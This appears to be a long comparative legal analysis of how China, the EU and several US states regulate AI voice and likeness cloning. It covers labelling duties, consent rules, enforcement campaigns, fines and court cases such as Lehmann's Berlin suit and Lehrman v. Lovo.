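| Company that generates the clip | Add a label that people notice, such as a spoken notice in audio or a sign on a video's opening frame. Write a marking into the file's metadata with the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. |
| Platform that distributes it | Check the metadata and show viewers a notice. Remind users to declare AI content and give them a way to do so. |
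| App store | Ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling documents. |
| User who posts it | Declare that AI made the clip. |

If a clip's metadata contain the marking, the platform tells viewers that AI generated the clip. If the marking is missing but the user has declared the clip as AI-generated, the platform says that AI may have generated it. If there is neither a marking nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the clip as suspected AI content. Only this last step could catch a voice cloned at home by someone who doesn't declare it, and it depends on how good the platform's detection is.

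Users can ask the generating company for a version without the visible label. The company may supply it if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. An advertising agency with its own caption style needs this exception, but a stranger who has copied a teacher's voice can also use it to get a file without the visible label. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, forge or hide labels, or to offer tools for doing so.

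None of these labelling duties requires the teacher's consent. On that point the Cyberspace Administration has proposed stronger rules.

### The draft rules on digital humans

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published 27 draft articles on "digital virtual humans", with comments open until 6 May. These are virtual figures that simulate a person's appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour or personality, whether a hidden performer or a computer controls them. Virtual livestream sellers are a common example.

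The draft's consent rule is stronger than the prompt in Article 14. Under Article 7 of the draft, any organisation or individual that uses sensitive personal information to model a digital human must obtain the person's separate consent, so a company that builds the figure would have to get permission itself. The draft also bars digital humans with a specific person's identifiable traits unless that person agrees (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). According to a Mondaq article on the draft, this will probably matter for "lookalike" spokespeople, whom a brand might otherwise describe as invented.

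According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), once a person withdraws consent, the company would have to delete their personal information and could not keep it in any form. The company would also have to delete the digital human, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian would have to consent separately.

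The effect of deletion depends on how the company made the copy. With zero-shot cloning, it can delete the reference clip and the stored identifier, and little of the person's information remains. With fine-tuning, the voice is in the model's parameters, so the clone still works after the company deletes the recordings. A ban on keeping the information in any form ought to cover the fine-tuned part of the model. Huang evidently considers this unsettled, since he or she advises retailers to specify in their contracts what happens to model parameters and old videos when the permission ends.

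The same advice shows why businesses dislike the rule. A retailer that pays to build a digital copy of an actor wants to use it for years, but the actor could end the arrangement by withdrawing consent. Huang also warns that an existing endorsement contract does not permit the brand to build a replica, and that agencies that sign on behalf of performers will have to work out how each performer consents in person.

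One clause in the draft concerns fraud more than dignity. It forbids using digital humans to "evade facial recognition, voice recognition, or other identity authentication mechanisms", according to Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes*. Using a cloned voice to pass a bank's telephone identity check would break this rule even if the owner of the voice had agreed to the cloning. Article 13 would require a sign containing the words "digital human" for as long as the figure is on screen, so a notice only at the start of a video would not be enough.

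The fines are small. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) sets out the steps in Article 24:

- First come warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the problem.
- A company that refuses, or whose conduct is serious, faces suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.
- A violation that endangers life or health and causes harm can cost 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 at most.

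The hypothetical cloning firm described earlier would lose $456,000 a year by adding a serious consent check. It would have to pay the 100,000 yuan fine about thirty times a year before the check saved it money. A six-month suspension, however, would cost it $1.14 million. Most of the firm's incentive to add the check therefore comes from the regulator's power to suspend its service and from the heavier fines available under other laws.

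CTILS criticises the draft for treating companies too much alike. A small platform would need the same technical and human review as a large one, and a supplier of basic infrastructure would have much the same duties as the company that controls the content. In *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*, a broadcast report on the draft, Yu Xun of East China University of Political Science and Law defends its broad coverage, arguing that rules focused on a few large platforms no longer fit when any user can create and publish a digital human. Both may be right, since the rules could cover every company in the chain without giving them all the same duties.

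The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have finalized the draft by early December 2026. Chen was still urging quick adoption in August, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the draft as at the stage where officials process comments. The stronger consent and withdrawal requirements are therefore still proposals. The regulator has finished related rules on AI companions, described in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They cover services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as the virtual He in the Beijing case, but not ordinary customer service.

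### What the campaigns have removed

Much of the visible enforcement comes in campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration announces a list of targets, local offices and platforms spend a few months searching for violations, and the regulator publishes totals. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) calls this an annual mechanism. The 2025 campaign on AI misuse ran for three months from 30 April. According to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), its first phase targeted missing labels, as well as face-swapping and voice-cloning that harmed the public.

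A narrower action in November 2025 targeted accounts that used AI to mimic public figures in livestreams and short videos selling products. Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025) reports that more than 11,000 impersonation accounts were punished. In February 2026 the regulator announced penalties over unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). A new four-month campaign began on 30 April, and MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) gives its results up to early July. Later figures, apparently for the second phase, come from the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). They deserve less confidence because the source is an incident database entry with a machine-written summary.

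| Action | AI products or apps | Posts or other items | Accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | CGTN |
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | none given | over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| 2026 campaign, to early July | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | MLex |
| 2026 campaign, September report | 2,400 | over 5.6 million | 49,000 | OECD |

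Between the first phases of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of posts sixfold. This could reflect stricter enforcement, more abuse or a wider definition of abuse. The wider definition certainly contributed, because the 2026 campaign also targeted disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content that the authorities call "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The totals do not separate unauthorised copies of real people from everything else, so they cannot show how many people like the teacher the campaigns have helped.

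TechNode (2025) reported that by 12 June 2025 Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. Its targets included tools that digitally undress people, unauthorised face or voice cloning, and unregistered services. Shanghai's figure for posts is equivalent to some 85% of the national total eight days later, so either enforcement was very uneven or the counts are not comparable.

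Still, some of these actions reach further than a court usually can. Removing an undressing tool protects everyone whose photo a user might have uploaded. MLex also reports that the authorities had taken down nine open-source datasets by July 2026. These takedowns affect developers who never run a public service, but they do not erase copies that people have already downloaded.

Other agencies enforce likeness rules under their own laws. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports the Beijing market regulator's first case over AI-forged images of well-known public figures in false advertising. The Advertising Law protects the buyer, so the regulator can punish the advertiser even if the celebrity never sues. Fines under the law can also be much larger than those in the draft on digital humans. Article 55 sets a fine for false advertising of three to five times the advertising fee, or 200,000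 to 1 million yuan if the fee is implausibly low or can't be calculated. If the advert was false, a bookseller like the one in Li's case could have to pay a fine as well as damages.

A common complaint is that companies can wait for campaigns to end, and there is some evidence for this. National campaigns on AI misuse ran for about seven of the sixteen months from May 2025 to August 2026, with the November and February actions in between. A removed app can return under a new name after inspectors move on, and removal totals would then count it twice. However, filing and app store checks continue all year, and the 2026 campaign tested this permanent system as well as individual posts, by examining whether large models had registered and had working safety reviews. Companies also act between campaigns. ByteDance suspended the function that had reproduced Pan's voice more than two months before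 the 2026 campaign started, though bad publicity may explain that as well as supervision does.

### The same powers and censorship

The deep synthesis provisions protect the government's image as well as people's voices. Article 4 requires services to keep to the "correct political direction". Article 6 forbids using them to harm the lawful rights of others or to "harm the image of the nation". The database in Article 10 for identifying illegal information also covers "negative" information. According to Biometric Update, the draft rules on digital humans also prohibit "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for views that contradict the official account of history.

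The Cyberspace Administration decides which voice-cloning services may stay online, and its other work shows how broadly it can interpret a word like "negative". In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against content that spreads pessimism. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) lists family trauma and complaints about bosses among the flagged subjects.

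Supporters of China's rules point to the risks of digital humans. Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, told China Daily that they are "highly deceptive and realistic" and could spread rumours or push people into buying things. Fraud and false endorsements need policing, but that does not necessarily require the whole Chinese system. The consent prompt, the complaints channel and the label would work without any political standard, so another country could copy them on their own. Real-name registration and the review of uploads are harder to separate from censorship, because they identify critics as easily as fraudsters. These two measures also provide most of the protection that makes the weak consent prompt acceptable.

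The deep synthesis provisions make no exception for satire. A comedian who clones an official's voice for a sketch would still need the official's separate consent and would have to work under a verified name, even if the sketch is clearly labelled and deceives nobody.

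## The EU: tell people the content is artificial

Under the EU's AI Act, a professional comedian who clones an official's voice for a sketch has to tell the audience that the voice is artificial, but does not need the official's consent.

Telling people that content is artificial protects everyone who sees or hears a copy, whether or not the person in it objects. Suppose an AI-made advert shows a well-known doctor recommending a pill. Thousands of viewers could buy it because they believe the doctor spoke. A notice that AI made the video warns all of them, and nobody has to prove whose face it is. The notice also works for fakes that copy no one, such as an invented customer praising the pill or a flood that never happened, where no one could bring a personality claim.

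Requiring disclosure also lets lawful uses continue. A film studio can make an actor look thirty years younger, and a company can greet its staff with an avatar of its chief executive, as long as they disclose it. No official has to judge whether the content is true or politically acceptable. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the principle as a "right to know" in a statement reprinted by CEPIC, a picture-industry association.

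Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to build a machine-readable marking into whatever their systems generate, and deployers, who use the systems professionally, to add a label that people notice. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marking. Deployers don't have to go back and label deepfakes made before August.

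### What counts as a deepfake

Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered. It must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and a person must be likely to mistake it for something authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret this definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

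The Commission says a deepfake must strongly resemble something "existing", but the match need not be exact. "Existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented face can be a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. Whether a clip falsely appears authentic depends on where it appears and what its audience expects, and its maker need not have meant to deceive anyone. Deployers must also consider more than the average viewer, because a clip can count as a deepfake if children or elderly people are likely to see it and take it for real.

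This test depends on whether listeners would take the clip for genuine. The Beijing court instead tested identifiability, asking whether listeners would connect the AI voice with Yin. The Commission counts a podcast that clones its regular presenters as a deepfake, but not an audiobook that replicates a voice for a fictional character, as long as listeners are not misled about who is narrating. A publisher could therefore clone a voice like Yin's for a character in a novel and credit an AI narrator without having to label the voice as a deepfake, even if every listener recognised it. The rule would probably not help Cheng either, because few people would mistake an anime picture for a photograph.

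A person's consent to being copied does not remove the duty to label the copy. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a chief executive's avatar congratulating employees on the year's results. The company has to label it even if the chief executive approved every word.

### The provider's duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text and make sure software can detect them as artificial (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*). As far as the technology allows, the marking must survive ordinary changes to the file and deliberate attempts to remove it. It must also work with other companies' detection tools.

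The Commission specifically includes face replacement and realistic speech in a particular person's voice. Minor edits such as removing background noise need no marking. A synthetic voice that lets a disabled person communicate also needs no marking, because the meaning is still that person's own.

PatientDesk AI labels its audio only in the headers, so the label is gone once the stranger saves the clip of the teacher and posts it. If the company offers its service in the EU, this labelling is unlikely to meet the duty, and the company may have to change the service.

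The marking shows that AI made a clip, but not who asked for it. In China, investigators can use the metadata and the provider's logs to find the user, but the Commission tells providers not to process information about the content's creator for marking and detection. This protects a dissident who makes a satirical clip, but it also means that the teacher can't use the marking to find the stranger.

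Open models leave a larger gap. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems even if they have a free licence, but the Commission excludes open-source components, including models, that are not systems in themselves. The Commission only encourages developers of these components to build in marking. The Qwen team therefore probably has no duty to mark speech made with the model it published, while a company that turns the model into an app does. Someone who runs the model at home can produce a clip with no marking.

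### The deployer's duty to label

Under Article 50(4), a deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it, no later than when people first see or hear it. The provider's hidden marking doesn't meet this requirement, because viewers would need software to find it.

The duty covers only professional use. The Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a YouTuber with advertising income is a deployer. But its examples of exempt personal use include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. The stranger who cloned the teacher therefore does not have to label the clip unless it is part of a business. The duty also does not cover harassment among acquaintances, such as Sun's.

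Businesses can fall outside it too. A company that hires an advertising agency is not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, and the agency then has to add the label. In China, by contrast, the bookseller that commissioned the videos of Li was jointly liable with the streamer who made them.

Platforms that only distribute other people's clips have no duties under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve markings and labels. Chinese platforms must check a file's metadata and warn viewers. The nearest EU equivalent is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so.

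A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A film with a de-aged actor could carry a notice in its opening credits. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. A manipulated picture that mocks a politician's decisions qualifies, but a fake picture of a celebrity doing something that never happened does not, unless it has a satirical or similar purpose. If a clip is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies.

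The EU therefore gives the comedian much more freedom than China does, but the exception only relaxes the labelling requirement. The Commission states that the exception does not excuse a deployer who breaches data protection or intellectual property law.

### What the Code of Practice asks

Article 50 sets goals without prescribing a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies can meet them. The Commission's AI Office appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) summarises the part for deployers.

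| Who signs | What they must do | What is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Try to keep metadata markings already in uploaded files. Prohibit users from removing markings. Offer a detection tool. | Keep fingerprints or logs of outputs. Let users add a visible label with one setting. |
| Deployer | Use the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent label. On video, show it at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. On audio, begin with a short spoken notice and repeat it in long recordings. | Let viewers open further details, such as whether AI generated or only modified the content. |

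Providers need both metadata and a watermark because each has a weakness. Metadata can include details such as the time of generation, but it is lost when someone records a clip from a loudspeaker. A watermark is part of the sound or picture, so it is harder to remove, though it usually carries less information. Bontcheva and colleagues would accept a single technique in future if a provider could prove that it works as well as the two together.

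The detection tool may be the most useful part of the code for someone whose voice has been cloned. It must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Signatories must delete an uploaded clip straight after checking it, and must let the person download a digitally signed, timestamped result. The teacher could use that result to show that a particular company's system had made the clip, and would know where to complain. For now, the teacher might have to try one company's tool after another, because signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together.

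The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing does not prove that a company complies, but authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

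### Authorities and fines

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

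A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The hypothetical cloning firm described earlier earns $2.28 million a year, so its maximum fine would be $68,400. If marking its audio drove away more than 3% of its customers, ignoring the duty would be cheaper even if the firm paid the maximum fine every year. The authorities' power to restrict a product or order it off the market is a much greater threat to a firm of that size.

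An inspector can easily check a provider by generating a clip and seeing whether the provider's detection tool finds the marking. The markings should also help authorities find unlabelled adverts, since a platform's software can flag a marked clip that has no visible notice.

The Commission's page on Article 50 mentions no fines or formal cases so far. The deployer's duty took effect only four months ago, and the marking duty for older systems took effect on 2 December. The European investigations into sexualised images, such as those made with Grok, concern a different problem, since a label would not make those images lawful.

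### A label is not consent

Article 50 does not let people refuse to be copied. The law firm Paul Weiss says the article requires transparency about AI rather than restricting it. The doctor can complain about a missing label, as anyone can, but not about the copy itself.

The AI Act separately bans tools that make intimate images without consent, but otherwise it largely leaves the legality of deepfakes to other laws. The Commission reminds deployers that they must also respect data protection law and national rights over a person's image and voice. It adds that platforms should ignore the label when they decide whether a clip is illegal, so a labelled deepfake can still be unlawful.

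### Data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground before it processes the teacher's recording. That ground can be consent, but it can also be a legitimate interest that the teacher's own interests and rights do not outweigh, so a company can sometimes process a face or voice without asking.

The GDPR still gives the teacher something much closer to a power to refuse than Article 50 does. The teacher can withdraw consent, object to processing that the company justifies by a legitimate interest and, in many cases, demand deletion. If the company refuses, the teacher can complain to a data protection authority free of charge or sue for compensation. The maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of turnover, is higher than under Article 50.

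The GDPR also applies to some people whom the AI Act does not require to label their content. It exempts purely personal or household activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover publishing personal information on a website open to everyone. A private individual who posts a clone of the teacher publicly may therefore break the GDPR. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a small group chat like Cheng's.

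The strength of the protection depends partly on whether a voice counts as biometric data. The GDPR generally requires explicit consent or another narrow exception for processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person. A cloning company can argue that it wants to reproduce the teacher's voice, not to identify the teacher. If that argument fails, the company cannot rely on a legitimate interest alone. A legal opinion on the website of the German actors' union, BFFS (2026), has a section on the voice as biometric data.

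### A dubbing actor's voice in Berlin

National personality law gives a more direct remedy, as a Berlin regional court ruling of 20 August 2025 shows. The claimant, Manfred Lehmann (CMS, *Lehmann v. YouTube*), dubs Bruce Willis into German (Hogan Lovells, *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*). A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two videos mocking the German government. Both ended by pointing viewers to the YouTuber's online shop.

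LG Berlin II (2025) treats the voice as part of the general right of personality, which German courts developed from the constitution. The YouTuber said the software had simply suggested an authentic, heroic-sounding voice. The judges replied that an AI imitation is no different from a human impressionist's, and cited a 1989 Hamburg ruling about an imitation of a dead comedian. It was enough that a significant part of the audience would think they were hearing Willis's German voice, even if not every viewer knew Lehmann's name, though some commenters had named him.

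The YouTuber also argued that he had bought the right to use the voice from the AI provider. The court found this irrelevant, because nothing showed that Lehmann had allowed the provider to make the voice and pass it on for advertising. The Beijing court had reasoned similarly about the contracts in Yin's case, but there the app operator owed no damages because it had bought the voice in good faith. The YouTuber had to pay because Lehmann's main claim was for unjust enrichment. Under German law, someone who uses another person's right without permission owes the value of that use, even if they were not at fault.

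Satire did not help the YouTuber either. The judges accepted that the videos had satirical content, but it targeted the government, not Lehmann. The voice served to attract viewers and customers, and the YouTuber could criticise the government just as well without it. The shop sold T-shirts with slogans such as "woke zero", and viewers might think that Lehmann endorsed them. The court added that the GDPR led to the same result, since Lehmann had not consented and his interests outweighed the YouTuber's.

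The court also counted the lack of an AI label against the YouTuber. If the new rules had applied, a spoken notice might have satisfied Article 50, but it would probably not have defeated the claim by Lehmann, the dubbing actor. The court was concerned that viewers would believe he had agreed to the use of his voice. People who hear that a voice is artificial may still assume that its owner licensed it.

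The court awarded Lehmann €4,000, or €2,000 for each video, plus €1,155.80 for legal costs before the lawsuit. It based the fee on evidence from a witness who had found Lehmann work for years and who put the minimum for a video advert at about €1,800. The YouTuber paid roughly what a paying customer would have, plus legal costs and interest. This compensates Lehmann but does little to discourage people from cloning a voice without permission, since they pay only if caught.

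For someone like the teacher, whose voice has no market price, a licence fee might be very small, and the right to stop the copying is worth more. Lehmann's lawyer sent a warning letter on 28 September 2023. By the end of October the YouTuber had formally promised not to use the voice again, but getting the money took almost two more years.

Lehmann's remedy came from German law, and personality rights differ between member states. Germany has a statute on images of people but none on voices, so the judges had to rely on case law and legal commentary. Denmark has drafted a bill that would protect people specifically against digital imitations.

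## US states: the person or their record label can sue

Unlike Germany, several US states protect a person's voice by statute, and these laws let the injured person sue for money without waiting for a regulator.

The best reason for letting the person copied decide whether to sue is that people differ over which copies of themselves they mind. A singer may enjoy a fan's imitation but object when a brewery uses the same voice. A regulator would have to guess which uses the singer minds, and the singer can also drop the dispute or settle it by granting a licence. This approach requires no state inspectors, and it gives no official the kind of power over speech that China's internet regulator has.

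Damages in US courts can also grow with the harm. A court can award the infringer's profits, so an advertiser who made more from a copy owes more, whereas the largest fine in China's draft rules on digital humans is about $30,000, however much a copy earns. US claimants can also use discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, to help prove their case. Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their voice can demand records that a Chinese claimant would struggle to get.

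Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. In 1988, however, a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advert in which a backing singer imitated her voice. Protection of this kind varied from state to state, and Tennessee's 1984 statute on the subject did not mention voices. Given the Midler ruling, Fowler and Fowler (2025) go a little too far in arguing that, without new laws, anyone could release a song in a famous musician's cloned voice without consent or legal consequences.

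### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's governor signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. The act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation.

The Act does not use the words "artificial intelligence". A simulation can come from a fine-tuned model, zero-shot cloning or a human impressionist, so a defendant gains nothing by arguing about the method. Article 4 of the Chinese court's Opinions refers to using a voice as training material, so a defendant in China could argue that it does not cover zero-shot clones, which copy a voice without training on it.

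The Act gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and three grounds for suing:

- Someone knowingly uses one of these without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds.
- Someone publishes, performs or distributes the person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it.
- Someone supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

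The 1984 statute had only the first of these. The second is a big change because it doesn't require the defendant to be selling anything. A former pupil who posts a cruel joke in the teacher's cloned voice could be liable in Tennessee, but not under a purely commercial right of publicity. The same joke made with the teacher's face might not count, because the legislature kept the older definition of "likeness", which covers only the use of an image for commercial purposes. The legislature may not have intended that difference.

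The first two grounds both depend on what the defendant knew. The Berlin YouTuber who said he had bought the right to use Lehmann's voice would have had a much better defence in Tennessee than in Germany, where he owed a licence fee even if he was not at fault. This defence weakens once the person copied has complained in writing. In *The ELVIS Act*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises AI companies to act quickly when they learn of unauthorised copying on their platforms.

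### When the record label sues

A record company can also sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, notes that the company doesn't need to hold the artist's publicity rights. This helps musicians who can't afford a lawsuit but whose label can.

The label's right to sue also weakens the argument that the person harmed decides whether to bring a case. The Act doesn't require the label to ask the artist first, so a label could sue a fan whom the artist would rather leave alone. The artist keeps some control, because a copy that the artist authorised doesn't violate the Act. The Act is less clear about what the label can recover. Its section on damages refers only to what "an individual" can recover, and the Act defines an individual as a human being, so a defendant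 will probably argue that the label cannot claim its own lost sales.

### Injunctions, damages and a criminal penalty

The amended statute, in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), lets a judge impound the copies while the case is pending, have them destroyed afterwards, and order the defendant to stop. The judge can also seize "instrumentalities" used in the violation. The legislature wrote those powers with printing plates and master tapes in mind, but a model fine-tuned on one singer's voice looks like a modern equivalent.

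Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a winning claimant recovers their loss, plus any of the defendant's profits not already counted in it. Only members of the armed forces on active service can recover triple damages and their lawyers' fees. The Act sets no minimum award. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 47-25-1106* (2026) lists no amendment to these remedies since the Act passed.

Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a $2,500 fine (Holland & Knight, 2024). A prosecutor could in principle bring charges when the person copied cannot afford to sue, but the cases that have drawn attention so far are all civil.

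The exemptions cover news, public affairs, sport, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses and works that portray people as themselves without passing for an authentic recording. The old statute exempted news and sports broadcasts outright, but the new one exempts each use only "to the extent" that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects it. The list therefore gives little certainty to a comedian who uses a cloned voice, because it protects only what the constitution already protects. Newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media are liable for an unlawful advert only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the use was unauthorised.

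### No judgment yet

No court appears to have issued a judgment under the ELVIS Act in the 29 months since it took effect. The estates of dead stars filed the two suits that have attracted the most attention.

On 25 November 2025 the trust that manages Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville, in what American Songwriter's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Under New Tennessee Law* calls the first major case under the Act. An advertising agency had hired Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer, to sing in a commercial that ran during college football games. The estate has licensed Cash's voice only twice since he died in 2003, both times for Super Bowl adverts, and it does not accuse Coca-Cola of using AI (American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit*).

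Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* reports that the company admits the voice is not Cash's but denies using a sound-alike. The admission does little to weaken its defence, since nobody thought Cash had sung in the advert. The test under the Act is whether listeners would readily attribute the voice to Cash, and a ruling on that would apply equally to AI clones.

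The first big test involving AI began on 6 November 2026, when Elvis Presley Enterprises and other holders of Presley's rights sued Suno, a company whose software generates songs from written prompts. They submitted almost 50 recordings as examples and allege that the voice in them is "readily identifiable" as Presley's, a phrase taken from the Act (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). They also make copyright claims, and want damages, an injunction, the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets, and a full record of the training data.

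Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and that it screens uploaded audio (Henderson 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). If the recordings are what the claimants say, those filters did not work well enough. The case is a month old, and a California federal court will have to decide whether Tennessee's statute applies to a product that people use everywhere. The country singer Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes in a separate proposed class action in Massachusetts (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*).

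### Illinois and New York

The law firm post *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* (2025) credits the ELVIS Act with guiding new legislation in other states. An amendment to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act took effect on 1 January 2025. It forbids distributing a recording or video to the public while knowing that it contains an unauthorised digital replica. The amendment defines a replica as a new, computer-made representation of someone's voice, image or likeness, in a work they did not perform in, that a reasonable person would mistake for the real person.

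Illinois's rule is narrower than Tennessee's because it doesn't cover tribute singers, whose voices are not computer-made. But it gives more help to people whose voice has no market value, because a claimant can recover at least $1,000, or actual damages plus the defendant's profits if that is more. The court can add punitive damages for a wilful violation. It may also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which encourages people with strong claims to sue and makes weak claims risky.

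Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which date from 1903, require written consent before anyone uses a real person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. A separate state law, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose the use of a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. An advertiser who knowingly omits the disclosure faces a civil penalty of $1,000 the first time and $5,000 after that. Audio-only adverts are exempt.

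The disclosure law therefore does not help a doctor whose face is used without permission to sell a pill, because the doctor is recognisable. The doctor would have to sue under the older statute, where labelling the advert is no defence. In the EU, the advertiser has to label the advert whether or not the person shown is recognisable.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed US ruling on a cloned voice applies New York's old statute. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage found work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In 2019 an anonymous user paid Sage $400 to record what the user said were test scripts for radio adverts, for internal use only. In 2020 another user paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised that they were only for research. Both accounts belonged to people at Lovo, a company that sells AI voices by subscription.

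In the summer of 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They traced the voice to Lovo, which was selling it as "Kyle Snow", and found that Lovo was also selling Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told their lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both characters. The actors say the voices stayed available.

They sued in May 2024. On 10 July 2025, Judge Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the claimants' account is true and asks only whether the law would give them a remedy, so none of these facts has been proved.

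| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | "Voice" includes an AI clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo sold subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Copyright: playing Sage's real recording to investors | Survived | Lovo had no licence to use it for promotion |
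| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright law allows new recordings that imitate old ones |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no suitable loss |
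| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law takes their place |

The actors lost most of their trademark argument on a point that affects every law on likeness. Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from, and Oetken reasoned that clients pay voice actors for the sound itself. If a voice were a trademark, he reasoned, Lehrman could sue a new voice actor for working simply because they happened to sound like him. That worry is harder to dismiss under the ELVIS Act, which can cover simulations by human performers, although its knowledge requirement should protect a newcomer who isn't imitating anyone.

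Lovo argued that the Civil Rights Law claim should fail because New York added a rule on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, so the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Judge Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image of a living person can count as a portrait, and he saw no reason to treat a voice differently. Lovo also argued that nobody could recognise the actors, but it had advertised its clones as practically indistinguishable from real voices. Oetken held that giving the clones invented names like Kyle Snow did not help Lovo's defence.

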